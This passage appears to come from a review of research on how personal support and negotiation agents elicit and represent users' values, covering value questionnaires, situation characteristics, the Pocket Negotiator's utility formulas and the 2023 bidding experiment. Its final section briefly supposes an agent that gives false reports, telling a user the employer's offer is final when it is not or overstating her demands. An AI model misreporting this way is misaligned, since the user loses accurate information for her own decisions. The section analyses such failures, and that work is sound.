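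An agent can take the setting into account with less effort from the user by asking about one action at a time and offering fewer answers. Moonen and Tielman used their seven researchers' judgements to make a shortlist of values for each action, then tested the shortlists with 135 people recruited online. Each person answered 19 questions about which value would most likely underlie an action. One group chose from Schwartz's full list and the other from the shortlist for that action. People with the shortlist answered faster, found the survey easier, and were no more likely to report that an answer was missing. Both groups said that they could give the answer they wanted for most questions.

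This doesn't prove that the shortlists were complete, because nobody saw both versions. For "work", the shortlist would contain achievement and self-direction but not security, which fell one point short of the threshold. A user who works mainly for a secure income would not find his reason there and might pick achievement without noticing anything was missing. It would be sensible to add an "other" button.

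### What kind of situation is this?

An agent that knows its user's priorities still has to recognise when a value is relevant. Someone who wants an exciting life may choose her holidays with that in mind, but excitement probably doesn't affect whether she eats pizza or salad. The method of Tielman and colleagues requires the user to say how each action and circumstance affects her values. In *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values*, Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to infer this instead.

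The researchers did not think that time, place and activity would be enough to describe a situation. If a woman is out with friends and some people she dislikes join the table, her phone would register the same bar and the same activity, but she would no longer be enjoying the evening. Conversely, a parent helps a child with a school project and attends work meetings in very different places, but both situations involve duty and thought.

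Kola and colleagues therefore described situations using eight psychological characteristics, the DIAMONDS, which the psychologist John Rauthmann and co-workers had developed for everyday life.

| Characteristic | A situation scores high if |
|---|---|
| Duty | there is a job to do |
| Intellect | it gives people a chance to show their intellectual ability |
| Adversity | someone faces criticism, blame or a threat |
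| Mating | potential romantic partners are present |
| Positivity | it is playful and pleasant |
| Negativity | it may cause stress or frustration |
| Deception | someone might be dishonest |
| Sociality | close relationships matter or could develop |

The researchers asked 150 people on the recruitment site Prolific to describe two recent situations that each involved one other person. The participants rated these 300 situations on 24 statements, three for each characteristic, with scores from 1 to 7. They also used a slider from −10 to 10 to show how far each situation demoted or promoted each of 21 values.

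The researchers then grouped similar situations. Automatic clustering produced only two groups, which were too broad to be informative about most values, so they defined eight groups by hand. They based these groups only on the situations' characteristics, not on the value scores, and counted a score of 4 or more as high. In five of the eight groups, at least one value had a clearly high or low average that differed significantly from its scores in the other situations.

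| Group | Situations | Values promoted or demoted (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| High duty and intellect, low adversity | 74 | Helpfulness 5.6, capability 5.5, success 4.0, self-discipline 3.7 |
| High positivity, low duty and intellect | 77 | Enjoyment of life 6.8, pleasure 5.8, an exciting life 4.0 |
| High intellect, low duty | 40 | Enjoyment of life 4.7, pleasure 4.6, broad-mindedness 4.0 |
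| High adversity | 10 | Safety −3.9, pleasure −3.5, enjoyment of life −3.3 |
| High negativity, the other defining characteristics low | 19 | Pleasure −3.6, tradition −3.1, creativity −2.7, equality −2.6 |

An agent could use these groups to explain its advice. It might tell a user that it suggests the party because playful, undemanding situations usually promote pleasure. Kola and colleagues preferred this approach to a model that might predict better but whose predictions could not be explained.

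The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 168 comparisons (21 values across eight groups), about eight would be significant by chance, but more than 50 were. The individual results are less certain, especially for the ten situations with high adversity. The researchers also fitted the groups to this collection of situations and would need new situations to test the groups. Some of the averages are of little use to an agent. Helpfulness averaged 4.4 in situations with high duty and low intellect, but it already averaged 3.7 across all 300 situations.

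In practice an agent would also have to work out the eight characteristics for itself, because users won't want to rate 24 statements before a meeting. In his doctoral thesis, *Enabling Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, Kola (2022) trained models to predict the characteristics of a meeting from features such as the user's relationship with the other person.

### Does personalization help?

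The groups describe how a situation affects people in general. Two people can agree that an evening of cards with friends is sociable and relaxed, but one may still be bored. In *Does Personalization Help?*, Kola, Isufaj and Jonker (2022) studied how much such differences matter for one value, enjoyment of life.

The researchers used 283 of the situations from 2020 and reduced the slider scores to three labels: promotes, demotes or does not affect. They trained four standard kinds of model on three quarters of the situations to predict the label from the eight characteristics, and tested them on the rest. The best model, a simple neural network, was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for random guessing. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

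Eight new participants then labelled the same situations. The neural network's accuracy fell to between 42 and 61 per cent when measured against each person's labels, with an average of about 53 per cent.

To personalize the model, the researchers used *active learning*, in which the program chooses the examples it learns from. It started with ten labelled situations. It then repeatedly asked the person about the situation whose label it was least certain of, and retrained after each answer. For seven of the eight people, the personalized model predicted better than the general one. Most of the improvement came within about 70 answers.

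So personalization helped, but the experiment probably doesn't isolate personal differences. The eight participants read about strangers' lives and were asked how each situation affected enjoyment of life "for the user". A participant who misjudged a stranger's feelings would lower the accuracy just as much as one who enjoys different things. Kola and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up adds noise, and would like to follow the same people through many situations of their own.

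The 72 per cent is best read as a result from 2022, when the researchers had small models and about 210 situations to train them on. They did not use the written descriptions as input because a model would have needed far more data to learn from them. Language models have since removed that obstacle. Better text processing would still not reveal whether this particular user likes cards, so the argument for asking her still holds.

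### General values or values for one setting?

Some of Schwartz's values, such as enjoyment of life, are relevant almost anywhere, but many are awkward to apply to a concrete decision. For example, officials planning a town's switch to renewable energy could ask residents whether they care more about security or self-direction, or whether they care more about preserving the landscape or becoming independent in energy. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) expected the second question to be easier to answer and more useful to the officials. They developed a method called Axies, after the Greek word for values, to find such context-specific values in what people write.

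Axies needs a large collection of opinions about one subject. A language model turns each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings get similar lists. A person then reads the opinions one at a time and writes down the values behind them. For example, a Dutch citizen who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote that loneliness and isolation were a bigger killer than the coronavirus, which suggests the value of mental health.

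The software shows each reader the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values that reader has already noted, so they see a wide range of views without reading everything. The reader stops when new opinions no longer change the list. Three readers then merge their lists with the software's help, starting with the two most similar values and deciding whether they are the same. Finally, they write a sentence for each value explaining what holding it means in this setting.

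Two groups of three researchers tried Axies on 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 measures and 3,221 about energy policy in the Frisian municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each person read for a little over an hour, and merging their lists of values took each group nearly two hours per subject. The four merged lists each contained 9 to 14 values. The two groups chose different names, but every value on one group's list had at least one related value on the other's. For instance, "planning for rainy days" on one energy list corresponded to "technical reliability" on the other.

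Liscio and colleagues then compared these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students in technology and policy judged how useful each value would be to a policy maker, and 72 crowd workers did the rest of the evaluation.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Usefulness for a policy decision in that setting | Context-specific values scored much higher |
| Clarity | Schwartz's values were clearer than the energy values; no significant difference for Covid |
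| Telling two values on a list apart | No significant difference |
| How often people found the values in opinions | Context-specific values more often |
| Agreement between people about which values an opinion expressed | Higher for context-specific values, but low for every list |

Context-specific values were easier to apply than Schwartz's, even though Schwartz's had been refined for decades. The value with the worst score for clarity was "distrust", from an energy list. The group had defined it as the view that government and large companies should not solve citizens' problems. Agreement was also low. If people often disagree about which values a short opinion expresses, a program that learns from their labels has no firm answer to learn.

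Axies finds the values that matter to a group in one setting, so a personal agent would still have to ask its user how she ranks them. Each setting also needs its own opinions and several hours of work, and a list made from residents' opinions may not suit health workers. An agent that follows someone through work, family life and illness would need many lists. The Delft group was drawn to values partly because one entry could guide many decisions, and the agent would lose that advantage. A reasonable compromise would be to store a few general values and attach specific meanings to them as they come up. The data give this some support, since self-direction and universalism each corresponded to several of the energy values.

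### Learning from conversation

Moonen and Tielman wrote in 2020 that many automated systems were not capable of a conversation about values. In *Contextualised Value Model*, Saveur (2024), a Delft master's student, built a robot to hold such conversations and gave it a memory of the values a person attaches to different everyday scenarios. In an experiment with 54 people, some talked to a robot that updated and used this memory, and others talked to one whose memory was random.

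The real memory made the conversations more personal and relevant. It did not significantly change how aware people were of their values, or how likeable and intelligent they found the robot. The last result is slightly worrying because it suggests that users may not think less of a robot that is wrong about them.

Language models can also infer values from conversations about other things. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, with an average of 159 exchanges each. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question version of the portrait questionnaire. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers for the 19 values in Schwartz's newer, more detailed list. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

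One possible reason is that people rarely mention the customs they take for granted. A related problem arose in *Value Faces* (2026), a later study of how people present themselves in different relationships. A language model rates each conversation separately on Schwartz's ten values, from 1 for the opposite of a value to 5 for a strong expression of it. In early tests, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. The researchers added a "no data" option and a second score for how much a conversation reveals, so that small talk counts for less. Any agent that learns from conversation needs something similar, or it will conclude that a user who never mentions her health does not care about it.

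Yun and colleagues also showed the participants what the model had inferred and interviewed them for two hours. People enjoyed seeing themselves from outside and discovering connections they had not noticed. They objected when the model read too much into a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or relied on a stereotype. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, a stronger conclusion than the moderate agreement supports. Users who find the agent's picture of them convincing may not think to correct it.

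A person's own account is not a definitive measure of their values either. Pommeranz and colleagues found differences between questionnaire and interview for all six of their participants, so a model's disagreement with a questionnaire may sometimes reflect something real about the person's values. Without a definitive measure, "moderate agreement" between the model and the person's answers cannot show which is wrong.

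Talking with an agent can change the priorities it is trying to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 people in the United States, in which interacting with a language model temporarily shifted their priorities towards "personal focus". This covers openness to change and self-enhancement, the values that concern a person's own interests rather than relations with others. An agent that discusses a career decision with its user and then updates her value profile may record a temporary effect of the conversation as a lasting priority.

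### Choosing between the sources

An agent can therefore learn from a questionnaire, from predictions based on situations or text, or from conversation.

| Source | Effort for the user | Privacy | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | One sitting, which many find difficult | The user chooses what to disclose | General answers that may not fit the setting |
| Prediction from situations or text | Little at first, more if the user trains the model | The agent has to follow the user's daily life or read what she writes | Treating the user like an average person |
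| Conversation | Spread over weeks, but often enjoyable | The agent collects intimate details, including about other people | Overrating what came up and overlooking what didn't |

A user can reasonably give seventy answers to personalize predictions for one value, enjoyment of life, but if each of the 21 values in the 2020 study needed as many, she would have to give 1,470. A practical agent would have to focus on the few values that matter most to her, or use answers from people similar to her.

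Privacy depends partly on when users can withhold information. Participants in the photograph study could take intimate pictures during the week and leave them out of the interview. A chatbot user has already sent her message by the time a model infers anything from it, and she may not know what it reveals. Yun and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred sensitive personal details from ordinary text almost as well as people could, and much more cheaply. Showing users the inferred values and letting them delete entries would give them back some control. Running an open model on the user's own device would also keep the conversations away from the provider.

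The sources tend to err in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them, as Pommeranz and colleagues recommended in 2011. The agent could start with a short questionnaire and use the situation to choose which values to ask about. Averaging sources that disagree would hide useful information. The senior manager's low score for achievement and his pride in his results would average out to a moderate interest in achievement, which may not describe him either at work or at home. It would be better for the agent to ask him about the discrepancy.

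## How a negotiation agent represents what its user wants

An employee who wants to work from home has to persuade her employer. Software that helps her negotiate needs information about what she wants, what she would give up for it and what the employer might accept in return. The Pocket Negotiator turns all of this into numbers so that it can compare every possible contract.

### Issues, weights and trades

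The subjects to be settled in a negotiation are called *issues*, and the possible outcomes for each issue are its *options*. When two people negotiate only about price, one gains exactly what the other loses, but with several issues they can trade. TU Delft's *Negotiation* page gives the example of buying a house, where the parties can discuss the moving date and the furnishings as well as the price. A buyer who is in no hurry might offer the seller a later date in return for a lower price.

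To find good trades, a program needs a way to score a deal. The usual method gives each issue a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and each option a score between 0 and 1. The score of a whole deal *b* is then a weighted sum:

*U*(*b*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of issue *i*, *bᵢ* is the deal's option for that issue, and *uᵢ* is the score of that option. Researchers call the result the deal's *utility* for that person.

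Suppose an employee and her employer have to agree on her salary and how many days she works from home. She wants more of both, and he wants to give less. She gives days at home a weight of 0.7 and salary a weight of 0.3, while his weights are the reverse.

| Deal | Employee's score | Employer's score |
|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
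| She gets the days at home, he pays the low salary | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
| She gets the high salary but no days at home | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |
| She gets everything | 1 | 0 |

Both sides would be better off with the trade in the second row than with meeting halfway on each issue. A deal is *Pareto-optimal* if neither side can do better without the other doing worse, and the set of all such deals is the *Pareto frontier*. The trade is on the frontier, unlike the even split. A Pareto-optimal deal can still be very one-sided. For example, the deal in which the employee gets everything is also on the frontier, because any change would make her worse off.

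Jonker lists four common negotiating mistakes in her 2007 application. One is "leaving money on the table", which the employee would do by accepting the even split when the trade was available. Another is conceding too much and ending up with too small a share. The other two depend on what the employee could get elsewhere. If she has another job offer worth 0.6 to her, accepting the even split would be one mistake and walking away from the trade would be the other.

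The weighted sum assumes that each issue contributes to the total independently of the others. A lease car is probably worth less to someone who works at home two days a week than to someone who commutes every day, but the formula gives the car the same score in both cases. According to TU Delft's project page, Reyhan Aydoğan and Jonker later worked on negotiations in which issues interact like this.

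### Positions, interests and values

In *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, Aydoğan and Jonker (2023) gave students a more detailed job negotiation. The applicant has a seven-year-old daughter and a newborn son, and has to look after the baby on Mondays and Fridays, when her partner works.

In the negotiation she might demand two days a week at home. This demand is her *position*. Her *interest*, the reason for the demand, is to look after her son on those days. This interest reflects the *value* she places on family life.

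If the employer refuses to let her work at home, a three-day contract from Tuesday to Thursday would serve the same interest, though she might turn it down because she would prefer to work full time. Looking for the interests behind positions is called interest-based negotiation. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised it, and the Delft group designed the Pocket Negotiator's questions around it.

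The "interests" in the Pocket Negotiator itself, such as family life, wealth, status and spare time, are closer to values. Below them the software has only the list of issues, so it cannot represent a need such as being at home on particular days. In the students' scenario, the options for working at home are none, one day or two days. A contract with Tuesdays and Wednesdays at home would get the full score for that issue but leave the applicant without childcare on Monday. A program that accepted offers for her would not detect this problem, which she would see immediately.

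### Preparation: asking people what they want

The Pocket Negotiator divides a negotiation into four phases: preparation, exploration, bidding and closing. The user starts by choosing a domain, such as job contracts, real estate, energy contracts or water management.

Jonker's 2007 plan called for models of the domain, the user and the opponent. In the finished software, the domain model contains the usual roles, such as employer and employee, the interests people in each role tend to have, a starting profile for each role, and the issues with their options. The user and opponent models describe what each party wants. Jonker wanted users to be able to inspect and change all three models at any time, but creating a new domain model requires a separate editor and someone who understands utility functions, so most users have to work with domains that experts have prepared.

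The user model is harder to build. Most people can say they would like more holiday, but few could say they like 30 days 2.5 times as much as 28. This example comes from *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), which reports three studies of how software should ask people about their preferences. In the first, people liked methods that took little mental effort, but they also liked some demanding methods that let them express more. In the second, people who wanted to add detail preferred expressing a feeling about an option to using a finer rating scale.

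For the third study, the researchers built four prototypes for finding out what someone wants from a job:

- In one, the user chatted with a virtual job agent, which a hidden person operated. A thought bubble showed what the agent had understood.
- Another let the user arrange sticky notes on the screen, with the most important at the top, and grouped job offers by how well they fitted.
- A third started from one of four ready-made profiles (family, money, career or self-fulfilment) and filled in typical preferences, which the user could change.
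- The last asked for the user's three most important interests and showed with bars how well each job offer served them.

Eight people tried each prototype for about ten minutes and then designed their own interfaces in two groups. Both groups wanted to see interests, preferences and example job offers side by side. Participants liked seeing how changing their preferences affected the offers. Most had trouble choosing just one ready-made profile, understandably, since many people want both a career and time with their family.

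The participants acted for a fictional 35-year-old father who wanted to change jobs, so none of them had to work out what they themselves wanted. Several also had backgrounds in fields such as artificial intelligence and design. The study is therefore better evidence about which screens people found clear than about whether the screens helped anyone discover an interest.

The next prototype adopted the three views. *Negotiating Agents* (Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues, 2012) describes how the user enters her interests in one panel, the software suggests preferences in the second, and the third shows job offers that fit. The researchers expected people to find it easier to state their values than their preferences in an unfamiliar domain. Pommeranz's own earlier study gives some reason to doubt this, since most of its participants found a values questionnaire difficult.

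The software still had to connect the interests to the contract. Pommeranz's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Designing Human-Centered Systems for Reflective Decision Making*, describes four workshops in which designers, negotiation experts and ordinary users made paper versions of a screen for this step. The workshops had 36 places in all. According to TU Delft's *Former Project Team* page, the master's student Ulas Ulgen then created a tool for entering interests and linking them to issues, and this tool became part of the demonstration version in the summer of 2013.

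In the version Jonker and colleagues described in 2017, the user first sets a slider for each interest to show how important it is compared with the others. She can also add or remove interests. For each interest, she ticks the issues it affects and then uses a second set of sliders to show how strongly it affects them.

### How interests become weights

For each issue, the software multiplies the values from the two sets of sliders and adds up the results. In an illustrative profile, the employee from the first example has family life as her main interest. Wealth matters less to her, and days at home contribute a little to it because they save money on travel and childcare.

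| Interest | Importance | Share for days at home | Share for salary | Adds to days at home | Adds to salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family life | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Wealth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Weight of the issue | | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Her interests therefore produce the weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In the paper's notation, *wₙ* is the importance of interest *n*, and *w*(*n*,*i*) is the share of that importance that goes to issue *i*. The weight of issue *i* is *w′ᵢ* = Σₙ *wₙ* *w*(*n*,*i*).

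The options need scores too, and an option can be good for one interest and bad for another. The domain model therefore contains a separate score *uᵢ*(*n*,*v*) for how well option *v* serves interest *n*. The full formula for a deal is

*U*(*b*) = Σₙ *wₙ* Σᵢ *w*(*n*,*i*) *uᵢ*(*n*,*bᵢ*)

Most bidding strategies can use only one weight per issue and one score per option. The software therefore merges the scores into an average, in which each interest counts according to how much it contributes to the weight of the issue:

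*u′ᵢ*(*bᵢ*) = Σₙ *wₙ* *w*(*n*,*i*) *uᵢ*(*n*,*bᵢ*) / *w′ᵢ*

It then scores the deal with the ordinary weighted sum, *U′*(*b*) = Σᵢ *w′ᵢ* *u′ᵢ*(*bᵢ*). Jonker and colleagues state as a theorem that *U* and *U′* are equal for every deal. This is because multiplying *u′ᵢ* by *w′ᵢ* cancels the division by *w′ᵢ*, leaving the first formula with the sums in a different order.

The translation gives every deal the right score, but the user's values can't be recovered from the weights. Suppose another employee cares about deciding where he works (0.7) and about status (0.3), and links the first only to days at home and the second only to salary. He also ends up with weights of 0.7 for days at home and 0.3 for salary. If the option scores match too, a bidding strategy will treat him exactly like the employee who wants time with her family. A place in the company nursery instead of days at home would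 help her but not him, and the weights don't show this difference.

Merging can also hide a conflict within one person. A user might care equally about family life and ambition, and working hours might matter equally to both. For family life, a three-day week scores 1, four days 0.5 and five days 0, and for ambition the scores are reversed. Every option then gets a merged score of 0.5. The software would treat her as indifferent to her working hours and might concede on them for a small gain elsewhere, although she has strong reasons on both sides and would probably want to think about the choice.

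The working system represented values when the user entered her preferences, but it calculated offers using only weights and option scores. The domain model, not the user, supplied the scores for how well an option served an interest. The user could see the merged results but not the separate scores behind them. Jonker and colleagues write that they validated the link between interests and utilities for job contracts and real estate, but they give no figures.

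In one of the project's four strands, the group aimed to represent preferences without numbers, but it converted users' answers into numbers because nearly all existing bidding strategies needed them. In their 2012 article, Jonker and colleagues list value elicitation among the topics they had barely covered or not covered at all.

### Exploration, bidding and closing

In the exploration phase, the parties talk without making offers. The user finds out what the employer cares about and updates both profiles, using the same kind of sliders for the employer's interests as for her own. She also indicates how competitive, cooperative and experienced each side is and how badly each needs a deal. The software can use this information to adjust its strategy.

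Negotiators rarely reveal their preferences in full, because the other side could exploit that information. A program can learn more from their offers. The Pocket Negotiator's standard method is a frequency analysis, which in its usual form assumes that a party cares most about the issues on which its offers seldom change.

The 2012 article describes a more elaborate method based on Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities from new evidence. The program starts with several hypotheses about the opponent's weights and assumes that he begins with the deal he likes best, then makes gradual concessions. Suppose the employer first offers a low salary with no days at home, and then adds one day out of a possible two. If his weight for days at home is 0.3, this concession reduces the deal's value to him by 0.15; if the weight is 0.7, the reduction is 0.35. A small first concession is more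 likely than a large one, so the program raises the probability that the weight is 0.3. If the two hypotheses began as equally likely, and the small step was rated three times as probable as the large one, the probability of the lower weight would now be 75 per cent.

A real negotiation gives the program little evidence, typically 5 to 30 offers. The reasoning also fails if the employer starts with a large concession to seem generous. Earlier research by Jonker and co-workers combined guesses from past offers with limited information that the parties chose to reveal. In their experiments, the resulting deals were on or close to the Pareto frontier.

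Once the software has both profiles, it can estimate the frontier and draw it as a line on a graph. The user can build an offer by choosing an option for each issue, clicking a point on the line, or pressing "Suggest bid". Two bars show how good the offer is for her and, by the software's estimate, for the employer. When he replies, she enters his offer herself. The software also advises her when to accept and when to walk away. In the closing phase, it summarises the agreement for her to print or email.

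The suggestions come from strategies that researchers developed for fully automated negotiation. One strategy in the 2012 article matches the opponent's moves, conceding about as much as the opponent concedes and taking back about as much as the opponent takes back. It then looks for a change that makes the offer better for the opponent without making it worse for the user. The strategy gives this extra gain to the opponent because if two programs both kept it for themselves, each would classify the other's offer as selfish and retaliate, and they might never reach a deal.

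The software leaves the user to hold the conversation and to judge moods and relationships. Its makers had another reason for thinking that a machine could not do the whole job, which was that the issues are not always known at the start, and the parties often discover what they could trade only by talking about their interests. An employer might mention that he needs someone in the office on Wednesdays, which gives the applicant with the baby something to offer. Negotiators built on language models can now hold this kind of conversation, but they still have to find out from their users whether they can work in the office on Wednesdays.

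Jonker and colleagues were already considering automating more of the negotiation in 2017. Two programs can easily exchange about 3,000 offers, far more than two people would. They suggested that the Pocket Negotiator could do most of the bargaining and consult its user occasionally before concluding a deal.

### Does bidding support lead to better deals?

Aydoğan and Jonker tested the bidding phase with 80 students. Each student negotiated the job contract twice, once with the software's support and once without it. About half had the support first. The unsupported version let them enter offers but had no graph, score bars or suggestions. In both sessions, the Pocket Negotiator's default strategy, Deniz, played the employer.

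The contract had six issues: salary, working hours, days at home, a lease car, a permanent contract and career development. With the five salary levels in the instructions, there were 540 possible contracts. Both sides preferred full-time work, so the students could agree on that issue without giving anything up if they noticed the shared preference. The researchers measured the final contract by its utility for the applicant.

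| Group | Students | Preparation | Average without support | Average with support | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | One lecture and a short practice session | 0.438 | 0.515 | Yes |
| Industrial engineering | 22 | None | 0.421 | 0.440 | No |
| Business administration | 34 | A negotiation course and a short practice session | 0.544 | 0.565 | No |
| All | 80 | | 0.478 | 0.516 | Yes |

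Overall, support raised the average by 0.038, or about 8 per cent. It helped 45 of the students, while 18 did better without it, 15 did equally well either way and two failed to reach an agreement both times. (The paper gives the first number as 44, but its own figures add up to 45.) Most of the gain came from the computer scientists. The engineers had similar technical training, so the lecture and the practice may explain why only the computer scientists clearly benefited, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as the bonus point the computer scientists earned for taking part.

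The order of the sessions complicates the result.

| | First negotiation | Second negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Without support | 0.503 | 0.456 |
| With support | 0.490 | 0.544 |

Students with support did slightly worse than those without it in the first negotiation, so the whole advantage came from the second. Aydoğan and Jonker suggest that the students were mentally tired by then and that support compensated. Practice may also have helped, because students who had already negotiated once could concentrate on learning to use the tool. Those who lost the tool after the first session may also have missed it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it provides no evidence that the software helps people who are new to both the tool and the negotiation.

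The effect on individual offers was clearer. With support, students made an average of 5.9 Pareto-optimal offers per negotiation, compared with about 2.4 without it. On average, they clicked on the graph 6.7 times and asked for a suggestion 2.2 times. In the supported session, the nine students who used neither feature had an average result of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the other 71. This doesn't show that using the features caused the better results, because students who explored the tool may also have been more motivated or more skilled.

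None of the students followed the software's suggestions throughout. If they had, Deniz would in effect have been negotiating against itself, and the applicant would have scored 0.58. That is higher than the supported students' average, and only 16 of the 80 matched it with support. Some students reported conceding more than the software advised, and the researchers suspect they found its advice too rigid.

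This comparison favours the machine, however, because the researchers had removed the part of the task that they thought required a person. The students received the applicant's complete preferences and an accurate description of the employer's, so they did not have to identify their own interests and the software did not have to estimate the opponent's. Because the two sides communicated only through offers, the employer could not explain himself or propose a new issue. The experiment therefore tested the bidding advice, but not the interest sliders or the translation of interests into weights.

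Aydoğan and Jonker acknowledge that the setting was artificial and that a different opponent might have changed the results. Evidence from similar systems is mixed. Their companion review, *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation* (2023), describes experiments by Johannes Gettinger and co-workers with the Negoisst system. Those experiments did not show that its bidding support led to more agreements, or to better or fairer ones.

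An employee using the Pocket Negotiator for her own contract would have to supply her own preferences, whereas the students were given theirs. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, a paper on fully autonomous negotiators, lists learning the user's preferences and the domain as a major challenge. If the employee's weights are wrong, even good bidding advice will lead her towards a contract she does not want.

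## How an agent can misrepresent its user's values

An agent misrepresents its user's values if it holds, acts on or passes on a wrong picture of what she finds important. The employee who gives days at home a weight of 0.7 and salary a weight of 0.3 could run into this in several ways:

- *A wrong model.* From the start, her agent has salary on record as her main concern.
- *A right model, wrongly applied.* The agent has her weights, but it gives an offer of "flexible working" full marks for days at home, although she would still have to come in every day.
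- *An outdated model.* The weights were correct last year, but her child has since started school and she would now rather have the money.
- *A false report.* The agent tells the employer that she will refuse any contract without two days at home, when she called this only a preference. Or it tells her that the employer has made his final offer, when he has not.

An agent with a perfect model can still make a false report, so checking the model would not reveal the problem.

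### What reversed weights cost

Suppose the agent has swapped the employee's two weights. The employer offers the trade that suits them both, in which she gets the days at home and he pays the low salary. The agent scores the offer at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

| Deal | Worth to the employee | Agent's score for her | Worth to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days at home, low salary | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
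| Even split on both issues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High salary, no days at home | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the user has told her agent to accept nothing below 0.6, it will reject the one of these deals that is best for both sides. It would accept the contract with the high salary and no days at home, scoring it 0.7 when it is worth 0.3 to her.

The mistake also keeps the agent from finding trades that would benefit both sides. The employer's actual weights are 0.7 for salary and 0.3 for days at home, the same weights the agent wrongly gives its user. In the agent's calculation, the two sides' scores therefore add up to 1 for every deal, so one side can gain only if the other loses. Every possible contract, including the even split, then looks Pareto-optimal. A better bidding strategy would not help, because it would use the same weights.

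The error is also easy to miss, because the even split scores 0.5 with either set of weights. An employee who tested the agent on a balanced offer would see the correct score. With the Pocket Negotiator, she would see the employer's offer, and a surprisingly short score bar might make her check her sliders. But a negotiation agent could reject the offer before she knew about it.

### Support, model and behaviour

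*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) defines misalignment in behaviour support agents as support that does not match what the user needs or wants. It distinguishes three comparisons that can reveal a mismatch. In its example, a user has told the agent his ideal exercise schedule and asked for reminders, but has since grown tired of the schedule.

| What to compare | A mismatch in the exercise example |
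|---|---|
| The agent's support and what the user needs or wants | The agent reminds him to do a workout he no longer wants |
| The agent's user model and the user's own view of himself | The agent has the old schedule on record, but he now wants more variety |
| The user's actual behaviour and the behaviour he desires | He wants to exercise but stays on the sofa |

People use behaviour-support agents to close the gap between their actual and desired behaviour, so the gap is not in itself the agent's mistake. But a missed workout can mean that the user needs more help or that he has changed his mind about exercising, and the agent observes the same thing in both cases.

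Chen and colleagues trace misalignment to faulty reasoning, to a wrong understanding of the user from the beginning, or to a later change that makes a correct understanding wrong. They then divide the changes by what has changed:

- the context, such as the weather or a special occasion;
- the user's inner state, such as stress, mood or illness;
- the behaviour the user wants, as with the exercise schedule.

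These changes last for different lengths of time: rain may be over by the evening and a cold in a week, but a new goal may last for years. If an agent rewrote its user's schedule because he skipped one run in the rain, a temporary mismatch would leave it with a wrong model of him.

Even when a user clearly explains why they reject a suggestion, the agent may not be able to tell what it got wrong. In *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues consider a user who rejects the advice to go for a run "because it is raining". The agent may not have detected the rain, or it may have detected it but lacked the information that he would rather not run in it. He may also want the agent never to suggest running in the rain. If the agent corrects the wrong problem, it may repeat the advice the next time it rains, or stop suggesting runs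 that he would have enjoyed.

The effect of a context on the user can change, as well as the context itself. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues include changes in this effect among their sources of misalignment in *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents*. For example, a runner who buys a good rain jacket may stop minding the rain. The agent would still detect the weather correctly, but its record of how rain affects him would be out of date. In the Delft method for deriving norms, this record is the weight of a contextual factor.

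### Support that is right by accident

Support can also suit the user even when the agent's model or reasoning is wrong. Chen and colleagues included such a case among the six scenarios they wrote.

Suppose Bob wants to cycle to work for the sake of sustainability, but his agent has recorded health as his reason. On most days the agent will still encourage him to cycle, so nothing will reveal the error. When it snows, the agent may advise him to drive for the sake of his health, although his reason for cycling has not changed.

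In a negotiation, an agent can likewise weight the issues correctly but be wrong about why they matter to the user. The mistake may become apparent only when the employer offers something new, such as a place in the company nursery.

Chen and colleagues describe the comparison between support and needs as the broadest of their three comparisons, covering the other two. Accidental correctness seems to be an exception, because on a dry day Bob's support fits his needs even though the model behind it does not fit him. They leave the type of misalignment blank for this case in their overview of the scenarios.

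This case is hard in practice because good results reinforce the agent's mistake about Bob's values. If Bob follows the advice every day for a month, an agent that learns from his responses will become more confident that he cares about his health. Asking whether he was happy with the advice would not reveal the mistake, because he was happy with it. The agent would have to ask why he cycles, or see what he does when it snows.

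### Who can say that the model is wrong?

Chen and colleagues treat users as the final authority on their own values. An agent can't inspect how people see themselves, so it has to rely on what they tell it. The researchers ask only whether the agent's support matches users' wishes, not whether those wishes are morally right.

This is a sensible rule for a personal agent, but it is harder to apply when people are unsure of their own values or give different answers depending on the method, as they did in the photograph study by Pommeranz and colleagues. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why don't you do what you said you would?* that direct questions about values can also produce incomplete or hypothetical answers that don't reflect what people actually do.

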